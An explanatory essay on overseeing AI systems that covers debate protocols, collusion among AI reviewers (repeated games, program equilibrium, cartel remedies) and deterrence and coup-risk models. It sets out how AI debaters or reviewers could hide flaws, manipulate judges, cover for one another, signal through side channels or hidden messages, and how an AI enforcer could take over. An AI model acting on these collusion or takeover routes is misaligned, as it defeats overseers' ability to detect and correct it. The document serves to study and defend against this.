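In a debate, the judge only has to test one number. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and says 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99. The judge can confirm that these add up to 26. Bob knows that the upper half has only 10, so he challenges that count, and Alice has to split that half in two again. Each time, at least one of her two counts must be false. After seven challenges, she might be left claiming that 99 is prime, and the judge can divide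 it by 3. A range that runs up to a 100-digit number would need only about 332 challenges.

Irving and colleagues show that the same is true of every problem in PSPACE. If *q* is the question, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the debaters' statements, and *H* is the judge's procedure, which gives 1 when Alice wins, then Alice can be sure of winning when

∃*x*₁ ∀*x*₂ ∃*x*₃ … *H*(*q*, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …) = 1

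Alice can guarantee a win if she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge finds for her. With no debaters, a polynomial-time judge can answer only the questions it can work out alone. With one debater, it can also answer questions in NP, the class where a "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. With two debaters who play optimally over a polynomial number of turns, a suitable polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE.

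A long debate could still take a person a long time to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the judge need not read it all. The number of places the judge must check in the transcript grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so squaring the size roughly doubles that number.

These results assume that the judge applies a fixed procedure without mistakes and that no debater can manipulate it into doing anything else. The theorem also allows someone to choose the right judge for each problem, so it does not show that any particular human is good enough. Finally, the question must have a definite answer, as questions about prime numbers do but questions about where to go on holiday may not.

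In the theory, the debaters have unlimited computing power and always make the best possible move. Each wants only to win, so neither would help the other. Real debaters will make mistakes, and Irving and colleagues note that they need to be about equally strong, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Training a model against a copy of itself makes it fairly easy to match their strength. Irving and colleagues describe the theory as an analogy and do not expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

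### An error nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knew which half contained the lie because he was assumed to have unlimited computing power. Real debaters don't have it, and a serious problem is that they may both know an argument is wrong without being able to find the error.

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two secret 300-digit primes. Both debaters can quickly test that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal its factors. The smaller factor of such a number must lie below its square root, so Alice divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. Bob would have to find the factor to know which, and nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to do that. If he challenges the wrong range, the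 judge will find no error. If he guesses right, Alice divides that range into ten again. Over six rounds of guessing, he would catch her in an average of one debate in a million.

This is the obfuscated-arguments problem. Bob could get around it here by running the quick test in front of the judge, but most subjects have no such test. A 300-page argument that a new reactor is safe might contain a mistake that both debaters suspect and neither can locate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, which Beth Barnes described in 2020, obfuscated arguments also appeared without anybody designing them.

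One reply is to make Alice write out her whole argument in enough detail for a human to check any part of it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras worked out a version of this in 2024. But it gives up the main attraction of debate. In the software audit, the coder would have to document every line in advance, instead of explaining only the few that the reviewer challenges.

### Betting on where the flaw is

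Prover-estimator debate is a newer reply in which Bob only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, rather than find the flaw. Alice, the prover, gives an answer, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that it is right. Alice then divides her argument into smaller claims, and Bob gives a probability for each. She picks one whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and divides that claim further. When the claims are simple enough, human judgment settles the last one. Alice gains or loses in proportion to Bob's error, depending on whether she got its direction right. She can also score in earlier rounds by showing that Bob's probabilities for the smaller claims do not fit the one he gave for the larger claim.

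In the example of the 600-digit number, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that he has no idea which. He therefore gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and the whole argument no chance at all, and these figures are consistent. Alice might bet that 90% is too low for one of them. If that claim is true, she gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and if it is false, she loses 0.9. Since she does not know where the factor is either, her average gain is

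0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Obfuscation no longer helps Alice, because she cannot use an error she cannot find to beat Bob's estimates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest prover there is an estimator that keeps her average gains low without using much more computing power than she does.

An honest Alice now has a harder job, because Bob can cast a little doubt on every step of her argument. Suppose the argument has ten steps and fails if any one of them is wrong. If Bob gives each step a 5% chance of being wrong and claims that at most one is wrong, then by his estimates the conclusion has a 50% chance of being wrong. Each estimate is off by at most 5 percentage points, so Alice gains little by challenging any one of them.

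The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires arguments to be stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each claim has at most probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability *ρ* × *ε* of changing. The ten-step argument has *ρ* = 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast such delicate arguments with a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective, when two thirds of them did. That argument has *ρ* = 4, so if each study has a 5% chance of a critical flaw, the chance of overturning the majority is at most 20%. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as *ρ* to the power of the number of rounds, so five rounds would take on the order of 1,000 debates for *ρ* = 4 and 100,000 for *ρ* = 10.

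If Alice knows only an unstable argument for a true answer, the procedure rejects the answer. Erring toward rejection is sensible, but it could exclude a lot of mathematics and perhaps engineering. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use debate only for other claims.

An earlier preprint defined stability wrongly, which made the main theorem incorrect, and a July 2026 version corrects it. The corrected theorem concerns averages, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular question. The computation Bob needs also grows very steeply with the number of claims he must consider at once. The bound includes a factor of 2³ᵠ for *q* claims, which is 4,096 for four claims and about a billion for ten.

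The largest gap is probably between proving that a good estimator exists and training one. The proof constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which developers would not have in practice. They would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar estimator, and the paper reports no experiments that test this.

### What judges do with the arguments

Experiments on debate need judges who know less than the debaters, but the researchers must know the answers to the questions being debated. Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge cannot see, so that they know more than the judge instead of reasoning better. This is practical, but not having read a document is different from being unable to understand it.

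Several teams tested debate with language models in 2023 and 2024, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the results as "some positive signs" for accuracy on standard sets of questions. The experiments usually compared debate with consultancy, in which one expert argues for an answer and nobody argues against it. Khan and colleagues (2024) used models of different strengths as experts and assigned consultants the wrong answer half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, so stronger consultants made the judges less accurate. Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weaker language models judge stronger ones on a wide range of tasks. They also tried letting the consultant choose which answer to defend, and this version was difficult to beat reliably.

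How much debate appears to help depends heavily on the baseline. If a consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always agrees will be right only 50% of the time, and debate does not have to be very good to improve on that. A real model that can say what it thinks may be right 75% of the time. A judge who always agrees with it also scores 75%, and oversight improves on that only if it helps the judge spot wrong answers without rejecting too many right ones.

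Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied this more realistic case. They recruited 192 people online and gave them difficult questions, 75% of which a version of GPT-4 answered correctly. Participants knew the model was usually but not always right. Half read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it freely, and the other half only talked to it. Reading both sides improved accuracy when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

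In a second study, participants read long answers from GPT-4 and then checked them online, some with the model's advice on how to do the research. With or without this advice, they became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Confirmation bias could explain this, since people who expect the model to be right may search for supporting evidence and stop when they find it.

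Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an encouraging experiment from 2022, in which people working with a model did better than either alone. On factual questions, participants who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to answer correctly. The researchers suspect that many of the successes came from people who gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. The advantage of doing this shrinks as models become able to correctly answer every question their judges can.

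No opponent replied to the arguments in either of the two new studies, so neither tested a full debate, and the model is now very old. The studies are therefore weak evidence against debate itself, but better evidence that a judge's expectations can cancel out the benefit of hearing both sides. Hiding which answer the model prefers would help, but managers usually know what their AI system has recommended because that recommendation is what they are reviewing. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, or choosing and training people who are less prone to bias. A majority vote helps less if the judges share a bias, just as panels of language models share mistakes.

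### When winning is not enough

Rivalry protects an outsider only on matters where the rivals' interests differ. Two oil companies in a patent dispute will readily expose the faults in each other's engineering, but neither will argue for a higher petrol tax. Two rivals may also both be hostile to the person who set them against each other. A presidential guard that defeats the army may still be disloyal to the president, and it is now the strongest force in the capital.

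Two AI debaters could share an interest in the same way. Suppose a company asks them whether it can safely remove the restrictions on their internet access, and both want the restrictions removed. If each cares only about winning, one of them will point out the danger. But if a debater values a win at 1 and unrestricted access at 100, it will leave the other's bad argument unchallenged. This differs from deliberate collusion because the debaters do not have to communicate. The zero-sum rule makes their scores opposed, but they may also care about things other than their scores.

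Debaters who care only about winning will tell the truth only if that is the best way to win. They may find it easier to defend a false claim that the judge already believes than a true one that depends on a method of reasoning the judge has never learned. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that convincing the judge to accept such a method might be impossible. They also worry that a losing debater might try a desperate lie, much as a player who is behind in the board game Go will often start a risky fight, because losing badly is no worse than losing narrowly. Judges could discourage this by awarding points on a scale instead of just naming a winner.

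A very capable debater might also manipulate the judge without making much of an argument. Irving and colleagues propose limiting this by keeping statements short and letting the opponent win by exposing the manipulation. That could work if the opponent notices in time and the judge still listens. If training makes both debaters honest, they may get out of practice at catching lies, and one of them could then start lying again and win for a while.

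Developers can directly measure how often the honest debater wins only on questions that people can settle, which leaves out the questions where they would most need a superintelligent system's help. As a precaution, they could let debaters argue that a question is too hard to resolve and reward them for showing this convincingly. A company could also give the critic only a veto, as with any other added reviewer. A plan that survived the debate would still have to pass the other checks, because it might have a flaw that neither debater could find or wanted to mention.

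## Collusion among those meant to check each other

Collusion is cooperation between actors who are supposed to check each other, at the principal's expense. It can defeat almost any check that involves more than one actor. Two missile officers can agree to turn their keys without orders, a clerk and a manager can agree to pay a fake supplier, and two debaters can agree to hide a flaw from the judge. Economists have worked out what it costs to prevent collusion among people who take bribes.

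### The inspector and the worker

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985; later journal version 1986) added a supervisor to the usual pair of principal and agent. In its main example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The factory's owner can see only that the parts have arrived, so an inspector examines a sample and reports the number of faults. If the inspector and the worker cannot secretly exchange money, the owner's problem is easy, because a fixed wage gives the inspector no reason to lie and the owner can cut the worker's pay after a bad report.

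Secret payments undermine this arrangement, because the worker can offer the inspector a share of the pay that a clean report protects. The owner could pay the inspector extra for reporting faults. But if the inspector and the worker agree in advance to pool their pay, they will send whichever report earns them the most in total. If every report earns the same total, neither of them gains from better work. Tirole showed that in this extreme case the inspector is useless at any wage. The owner does better if the inspector's pay can depend on some other sign of quality, such as the number of parts that customers return.

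The problem is also milder if the inspector can hide faults but not invent them, and if the worker can offer a bribe only after the inspection. Say the worker loses £100 when the inspector reports a fault. The worker will pay up to £100 for silence, so the owner must offer the inspector at least that much for a report. In general,

reward needed = agent's loss from a report × share of a bribe that reaches the supervisor

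If hiding the bribe wastes half of it, a reward of £50 is enough, so anything that makes bribery awkward saves the owner money. Adding inspectors also lowers the reward needed. If any one of five inspectors can report the fault and claim the reward, the worker has to outbid the reward for each of them, so just over £20 is enough. But if the five negotiate as a group, the worker has to outbid only one reward, and the owner must offer £100 again.

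The reward for refusing to collude has to grow with what the agent stands to gain, which is discouraging for AI oversight. A system that expected to gain control of a company's computers could promise an AI overseer a share of whatever it got from them. The company might have nothing comparable to offer.

Tirole expected most hidden payments to be favours rather than cash. He cited the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French state tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers and were poor sources of information about their own workshops. Long relationships make such favours easier to return, which Tirole thought helped explain why organisations use outside consultants and why governments move civil servants between posts.

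Offering a bribe is risky for an agent because it reveals that there is something to hide. Felli, an economist at the London School of Economics, studied arrangements in which the principal pays someone to leave a secret deal and report what they learned while negotiating. The agent then has less reason to start negotiating, and the principal can prevent collusion more cheaply.

### Frauds with more than one thief

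The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly asks its members about frauds they have investigated inside organisations. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories.

| Number of perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $696,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $1,490,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $2,798,000 |

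Nearly half of the frauds involved collusion, so it is not unusual. ACFE suggests that groups cause larger losses partly because they can bypass controls that would stop one person. That is plausible, but large thefts may also need more people, and a group may be more likely to include someone senior. Owners and executives caused a median loss of $475,000, about nine times the figure for ordinary employees. The survey therefore cannot be used to determine how much of the groups' larger losses is due to collusion itself. It also omits undiscovered schemes, which may include the most successful collusion.

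Employees often colluded with people outside the organisation. The median loss was $200,000 when other employees took part, $240,000 when a supplier did and $372,000 when a customer did. Dividing duties between a clerk and a manager gives little protection if the supplier takes part in the fraud, because the manager checks the clerk's request against a delivery note that the supplier wrote.

### When a secret deal lasts

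People can collude without bribes. Those who deal with each other repeatedly may cover for each other because each expects to benefit later, and the same could be true of AI systems.

Imagine two AI reviewers that check each other's work every week. Each gets a payoff of 10 in any week when both overlook the other's mistakes. A reviewer that reports its partner gets 15 that week, but the partner stops cooperating, and from then on each gets only 4 a week. Let *δ* be the weight that a reviewer puts on next week compared with this week, so that if *δ* is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next week is worth 9 now. Covering for each other indefinitely is worth

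10 + 10*δ* + 10*δ*² + … = 10 ÷ (1 − *δ*)

Reporting is worth 15 now and 4 in every later week, which comes to 15 + 4*δ* ÷ (1 − *δ*). Collusion can last if it is worth at least as much as reporting. Multiplying both sides by (1 − *δ*) gives 10 ≥ 15 − 11*δ*, so *δ* must be at least 5 ÷ 11, or about 0.45. In general, collusion can last when

*δ* ≥ (defect − collude) ÷ (defect − punished)

If the company adds a reward that raises the payoff for reporting from 15 to 30, the threshold becomes (30 − 10) ÷ (30 − 4), or about 0.77. The reward breaks up pairs whose *δ* lies between 0.45 and 0.77 but has no effect on more patient ones. To break up a pair with a *δ* of 0.95, the payoff for reporting would have to exceed 124, and with a *δ* of 0.99 it would have to exceed 604. This matters because nobody knows how patient an advanced AI system would be. One that starts every task with no memory might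 give later weeks no weight, while one that cares about the distant future might value next year nearly as much as today.

The value of *δ* also depends on whether the two reviewers will meet again. If the reviewers are perfectly patient but the company splits up pairs at random, a *δ* of 0.77 corresponds to partnerships that last a little over four weeks on average. If the company offered the reward and changed partners more often than that, collusion would be unprofitable, unless a reviewer's new partners punished it for what it did to the old one.

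Secrecy helps in a similar way. If the partner takes three weeks to notice the betrayal, the reporter collects 15 in each week, and the condition applies to *δ*³ instead of *δ*. The threshold for *δ* is then about 0.77 even without the reward, so in this example three weeks of anonymity has the same effect as doubling the payoff for reporting.

These calculations show when collusion can last, but not how likely it is to start. It can start without any discussion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a 2020 simulation by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing programs learned by trial and error. The programs came to charge prices above competitive levels, although they never communicated and nobody had programmed them to collude.

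### Drexler's conditions

Eric Drexler's plan to divide work among many AI systems depends on preventing collusion between them. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he sets out six conditions that favour collusion and six that disrupt it.

| | Favours collusion | Disrupts collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Few | Many |
| Effect of a defector | The plan still works | The plan fails |
| Similarity | Shared histories and aims | Different histories and opposed aims |
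| Communication | Any two actors can talk freely | Information flows through a few limited channels |
| Decisions | Repeated, and visible to the others | Made once, and hard to observe |
| Knowledge of the situation | Everyone knows all of the above | Actors lack this knowledge |

Drexler argues that engineers would want most of the conditions that disrupt collusion anyway. The competing proposers and critics in his scheme have opposed aims, and any one critic could expose a misleading answer. To get stable results, engineers would use fixed models that treat each question as new, so a system could not reward a partner later for keeping quiet. He concludes that collusion among superintelligent question-answering systems "can readily be avoided", even if no single system is trustworthy. He dates the idea to around 1990, when the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish it.

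The repeated-game calculation supports several of these conditions, but the word "readily" is hard to justify. Drexler assumes developers can control what information the systems receive during training and use. That is fairly plausible for a system that answers one question and then stops, but less so for an agent that works on the internet for a month. Companies also have commercial reasons to create conditions that favour collusion, since the cheapest way to staff a project may be to run many copies of the best available model with a shared memory.

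Drexler has defended his claim as one about what is possible. He says some arrangements resist collusion, so an example of one that doesn't is no refutation. The logic is sound, but a company also needs a way to tell whether its own arrangement resists collusion.

### Agreement without a conversation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, thinks that using AI systems to check one another will fail if the systems are very capable. If 20 superintelligent systems would all do better by cooperating than by exposing one another, he considers it arrogant for humans to assume they can design a situation in which the systems fail to cooperate. Each system could model how the others think and cooperate if it judged that enough of them would do the same, even if their goals differed. He thinks humans could not join the bargain because they could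 not model the systems well enough to know which promises to believe.

In 2004, the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz described a precise version of this kind of cooperation, which he called program equilibrium. Each player chooses a program to play for it, and each program can read the other's code before acting. Suppose the two reviewers meet only once. Each gets 10 if both keep silent and 4 if both report. If only one reports, it gets 15 and the silent one gets 0. An ordinary player should report, because it gets more by reporting whatever the other player does.

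Now suppose both players submit a program that keeps silent if the other program is identical to it and reports otherwise. The programs match, so both keep silent and each player gets 10. A player who submitted anything else would cause the other program to report and would get at most 4, so neither gains by switching, even though they meet only once and exchange no messages. One-off decisions therefore do not prevent collusion if the systems can read each other's code.

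An agreement that depends on matching code exactly is fragile, since one extra space would break it. A program could allow for differences by cooperating whenever it could prove that the other would. But nobody can yet reliably predict what a neural network will do from its weights, and a system that could would also have to know that the network it was inspecting was the one in use. Developers can withhold both the weights and that confirmation. The systems might still predict one another from general knowledge of how companies train such models, but they would be less certain, which would give each more reason to report the others.

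Two systems with different aims could form a temporary alliance even if, as some of Yudkowsky's critics reply, they would be rivals for the same resources. If each values total control at 1 and being shut down at 0, an alliance that ends in a coin toss for control is worth 0.5 to each, so both would prefer it to exposing each other and being shut down. The alliance would be worthless only if their aims were exact opposites, and Yudkowsky doubts that developers could control a system's aims that precisely.

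A better reply is that humans can form alliances with AI systems too. A system that expected its partner to win a later struggle between them might do better by revealing the plan to humans now, particularly if its developers had partly succeeded in giving it good aims. It would need to believe that humans could still protect it afterwards.

Drexler thinks dismissing his approach would take something close to a theorem. Yudkowsky doesn't expect a proof. He accepts that some possible group of superintelligent systems would not cooperate with each other, but doubts that current training methods can produce such a group. So their disagreement is largely about engineering, and no experiment can settle it until there are systems that can predict each other well.

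A middle view is that large, carefully designed ensembles may resist collusion but two-player debate may not. Drexler's own conditions support this view, because a debate has only two actors, often copies of one model, who take turns making statements that both can read. The main condition in debate's favour is that one honest debater is enough to expose a lie.

In a larger ensemble, designers can also give each system a much narrower influence. For instance, a delivery company looking for the shortest route could use an ordinary program that eliminates groups of routes after proving they are too long. The AI systems would only suggest where the program should search next. Bad suggestions would slow it down but could not make it accept a wrong answer, so the systems would gain very little by colluding. But no such program exists for most of the tasks people would want a superintelligent system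 to do.

### Twenty copies

Adding overseers helps much less when they are copies of each other. Suppose 20 AI systems see evidence of a dangerous plan, and each has a 10% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If they all make the same decision, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single system.

Five independent models with four identical copies of each would all keep silent 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so the company should count models instead of accounts. Even full independence helps much less if each system keeps silent with probability 0.99, because all 20 then do so 82% of the time.

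Copies with different instructions will not always act alike, but a copy deciding whether to report might reason that the others are thinking the same way and will reach the same answer. If both reviewers in the one-off game above reason like this, they will expect either to both stay silent and get 10 each, or to both report and get 4 each. Neither would expect to get the 15 for reporting alone, so a reward for being the only one to report would not tempt them. To get them to report, the company would have to pay each of them more than 6 extra even when both reported.

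Drexler has suggested treating copies as one source of information and giving opposed roles, such as designer and tester, to different models. He would also deny copies a shared clock, to make it harder for them to time their actions together, and would test them by rerunning them from saved states. Using different models seems the most useful of these precautions, but the studies of language-model panels found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Such models may also learn similar ways of reasoning about one another.

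### Two suspects in separate rooms

Complexity theorists have found a check that works even when the systems cooperate fully, as long as they cannot communicate during questioning. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988) introduced it in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* to avoid some unproved assumptions in cryptography. A verifier with limited computing power questions two provers whose computing power is unlimited, and both may try to make it accept a false claim. *Verifier Non-Locality in Interactive Proofs* (2018) traces the idea to a detective who questions suspects in separate rooms. According to *State of the Art Report* (2023), the suspects may agree on a strategy before the detective separates them, but they cannot adjust it together afterwards.

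For example, two provers, Alice and Bob, claim that three colours are enough to colour a map so that no neighbouring countries match. The map has 100 borders. The verifier picks one at random and asks Alice for the colours of the countries on both sides. It then tosses a coin to choose one of those countries and asks Bob for its colour. The verifier rejects the claim if Alice's two colours match or if Bob's answer differs from hers.

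If Alice were the only prover, she could name two different colours for any border the verifier picked. But Bob hears the name of only one country and doesn't know which border it came from, so his possible answers amount to a fixed colouring of the whole map. If the claim is false, at least one border in his colouring has the same colour on both sides. When the verifier picks that border, Alice has to name two different colours, so at least one conflicts with Bob's. The coin toss exposes the conflict at least half the time.

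The provers therefore fail at least one round in 200 on average, whatever they agreed beforehand. Over 1,000 rounds, their chance of passing every round is at most (199 ÷ 200)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is less than 1%.

A verifier could ask for the full colouring of such a small map, but the method also works for claims whose proofs are too long to write out. With one prover, a polynomial-time verifier can check claims in PSPACE, the class that also appears in the theory of debate. With two isolated provers, it can check every claim in NEXP, where a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. The proof for a 100-symbol question could therefore be around 2¹⁰⁰ symbols long. Checking one border at a time would take too long at that scale, so the provers have to encode their answers in a way that makes a single inconsistency affect a large share of the possible questions.

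*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) extends the method to trained AI systems. Both provers have the same training objective, so the verifier does not rely on rivalry between them. The paper proves that the stable outcomes of the training game match valid proof systems, even if the provers share a plan and a source of random numbers. Ordinary training is not guaranteed to reach one of those outcomes.

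This is probably the best answer to Yudkowsky's objection for the questions it covers, because the verifier can assume that the provers are colluding. They can even be copies of one model. But it covers only formal questions, so a verifier can check whether a design meets a precise specification but not whether a city would be wise to build it.

The provers must also be isolated from each other, which is harder to arrange for software than for suspects. Two programs on the same computer might signal to each other by varying their memory use or response time. A careless verifier could also pass information between the provers by basing a question to Bob on something Alice said. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated with one another.

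### Remedies from cartel law

Most oversight questions are not formal, so overseers also need ways to make collusion less attractive. Governments have long dealt with cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers. Idowu and colleagues examine which of the usual remedies for cartels could apply to AI agents. They propose interventions and discuss their weaknesses, but do not test them together.

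One remedy is leniency for the first member of a cartel to confess. When the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Since only the first to confess gets full immunity, each member has to worry that another will confess sooner. An AI developer could similarly promise that the first agent to report a scheme would keep its access while the others lost theirs.

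A promise of immunity might mean little to an AI agent. A company is still the same company when fines are imposed, but developers can copy, reset or retrain an agent, so it may be unclear who would receive the immunity. An agent could also learn to collude by trial and error, like the pricing programs, without representing what it does as collusion, and so have nothing to confess. Leniency would probably work best on agents that knowingly plan to collude and care about what happens to them afterwards, which are also the most dangerous.

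Rewards for whistleblowers are more likely to work, because the whistleblower can be a separate agent that gains nothing from the scheme. Among people, tips exposed 43% of the frauds in the ACFE survey, nearly three times as many as any other method, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Idowu and colleagues suggest having agents watch messages and shared records without taking part in the work, and earn a bounty when an overseer confirms a report.

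A bounty also encourages false reports, so the overseer has to penalize them. If a confirmed report earns 100 points and a false one loses 25, an agent gains on average by reporting whenever it thinks its chance of being right is above 25 ÷ 125, or 20%. A higher penalty leads to fewer but more reliable reports. This assumes that the overseer can tell true reports from false ones. AI agents have an advantage over people here, because they can cite an exact line in a log. But if the evidence is a pattern in a network's internal activity, or a plan that no human can follow, the overseer may be unable to confirm even an honest report.

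Agents could also stage offences and take turns reporting them to share the profit. If the bounty for reporting is 30 and the penalty for offending is 20, the pair gains 10 each time. To prevent this, the bounty has to be smaller than the penalty, which is impossible if the overseer can't effectively penalise the offender.

Protecting whistleblowers from retaliation may do more than rewarding them. In the example of the two reviewers, a reporter's payoff falls to 4 a week when its partner stops cooperating. If the company guaranteed the reporter 10 a week instead, the threshold for *δ* would become (15 − 10) ÷ (15 − 10) = 1, and any reviewer that put less weight on next week than on this one would report its partner. No finite reward can raise the threshold to 1. Idowu and colleagues describe a similar rule that Banerjee proposed in 2023 for pricing programs. A regulator promises to make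 up the lost income of the first seller to cut its price, but only if the others retaliate. If the promise is credible, every seller has a reason to cut its price first, and the regulator never has to pay.

Staff rotation needs more adaptation. Agencies rotate inspectors partly because people who work with an industry for years may adopt its point of view. Forced absences can also expose a fraud that needs constant attention. ACFE found a median loss of $250,000 in cases where the perpetrator refused to take holidays, compared with $104,000 overall. A developer can reassign AI reviewers and erase their memories after every task. But replacing a reviewer with a copy of itself does not bring a new point of view, and copies may not need a shared history to cooperate. Rotation is more promising if the replacement is a different model. Idowu and colleagues cite work by Keppo and colleagues in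 which using more agents, and more varied ones, reduced collusion among language models.

Some remedies work by keeping information from the colluders. In a sealed-bid auction, a cartel member can undercut the agreed price before the others can respond. The European Commission got container shipping companies to stop announcing their intended prices, because the announcements helped them coordinate. Developers could delay or combine the information that agents receive about one another, or limit messages to a fixed form. This would make betrayal harder to notice and so collusion harder to sustain. It would not stop all communication, since experiments by Motwani and colleagues show that language models can hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

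These limits could also make it harder for agents to report each other. An agent that can send only delivery times and part numbers has no way to tell anyone that its partner is falsifying them. Developers who restrict communication between agents should therefore give each agent a channel to the overseer that its partners cannot read or block.

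## Penalties and enforcement

To discourage a determined agent, someone must be able to impose a consequence that the agent would rather avoid. Most of the other checks only inform an overseer or delay the agent. If a bookkeeper finds an unmatched payment, the clerk who made it can try again unless somebody dismisses the clerk or calls the police. Requiring a second signature stops a bad payment, but the clerk can still wait for a more careless manager.

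### How large a penalty must be

A penalty deters an agent that cares only about its own payoff if

chance of punishment × penalty > gain from misconduct

Suppose cheating gains an agent 100 and overseers punish one cheat in five. To deter cheating, the penalty must exceed 100 ÷ 0.2 = 500, assuming the agent keeps the 100 even when caught. If the overseers can take it back, the agent keeps it only four times in five, and any penalty above 400 is enough.

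When punishment is unlikely, the penalty needed to deter an agent may exceed everything the agent has to lose. The Indonesian villages in Olken's experiment normally had a 4% chance of an audit. Even if every audit had exposed every theft, an official would have had to lose more than 25 times the stolen amount for the penalty to deter theft. An agent with only 200 to lose will cheat for a gain of 100 unless overseers punish more than half of all cheating. Leniency for confessors and rewards for whistleblowers help by raising the share of cheating that is punished.

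Wrongful punishment weakens deterrence. If overseers punish cheaters 20% of the time and mistakenly punish honest agents 5% of the time, cheating raises an agent's chance of punishment by only 15 percentage points. To deter an agent that would gain 100 by cheating, the penalty must then exceed 100 ÷ 0.15, or about 667. Making every penalty as harsh as possible doesn't help, because an agent that already faces deletion for a small lie loses nothing more by doing something worse.

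### When success removes the enforcer

A clerk who steals £40,000 does not weaken the police. But a general who overthrows the government gains control of the courts, and an AI system that took over its developer's computers could prevent anyone from shutting it down. Identifying the culprit afterwards achieves nothing, since everybody knows who led a successful coup. Only failed attempts carry a penalty, so deterrence requires that

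chance of failure × penalty > chance of success × gain

If the gain is 100, the penalty needed rises steeply as success becomes more likely.

| Chance of success | Penalty for failure must exceed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 25 |
| 50% | 100 |
| 90% | 900 |
| 99% | 9,900 |

A penalty of 600 would deter the cheat in the first example and an agent with a 50% chance of taking over, but not one with a 90% chance. Overseers cannot keep raising the penalty, because no agent can lose more than everything it has, so they have to use the other checks to keep the chance of success low. Monitoring still helps if it reveals the attempt early enough for someone to interrupt it.

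### The guardianship dilemma

A ruler too weak to punish powerful subjects can build an army, but an army strong enough to protect the ruler may also be strong enough to overthrow the ruler. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. Coups caused more than two thirds of the irregular changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, according to figures cited in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015). Developers would face a similar problem if they used one superintelligent system to enforce rules on others.

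In the simple version of the dilemma, a more dangerous enemy forces the ruler to build a stronger army, and the stronger army makes a coup more likely. McMahon and Slantchev argue that this overlooks what happens after the coup. When Mali's army overthrew the president in 2012, for example, the country still had to deal with the Tuareg rebellion.

Their model gives the army a strength *s*, which combines its resources with its general's skill. The ruler's own guards have a strength of 1, so a coup succeeds with probability *s* ÷ (*s* + 1). Whoever is in power afterwards, the army must fight an enemy of strength *T* and wins with probability *s* ÷ (*s* + *T*). Ruling the country is worth 1 to the general, and serving a ruler who survives is worth *b*. A coup costs the general *c* even if it succeeds, and losing either fight leaves him with nothing. The two choices are then worth

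loyalty = *b* × *s* ÷ (*s* + *T*)

coup = [*s* ÷ (*s* + 1)] × [*s* ÷ (*s* + *T*)] − *c*

McMahon and Slantchev use *b* = 0.25 and *c* = 0.30 in their graphs. With these values, a general whose army has strength 4 rebels when the enemy has strength 1, because loyalty is worth 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 and a coup is worth 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.30 = 0.34. When the enemy has strength 4, loyalty is worth 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 and a coup is worth 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.30 = 0.10. He then stays loyal because he is less likely to survive to enjoy power.

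A ruler who knows that the enemy is weak can prevent the coup by keeping the army smaller. With these numbers, the best army for fighting the weak enemy would have a strength of 3, but the general stays loyal only if its strength is at most about 2.2. The ruler therefore accepts a 69% chance of defeating the enemy instead of 75%. No coups occur in the model as long as the ruler knows how strong the enemy is.

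The danger of a coup returns when the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does, as is likely, since assessing enemies is part of an army's job. A ruler who prepares for a strong enemy but faces a weak one ends up funding a coup, while one who underestimates the enemy has a loyal army that may lose the war. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that disloyalty comes more from uncertainty about the threat than from the threat itself.

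An AI enforcer would probably know more than its owners about how dangerous the other AI systems were. It might cooperate with humans while those systems threatened it too, and its owners might not notice when that threat ended.

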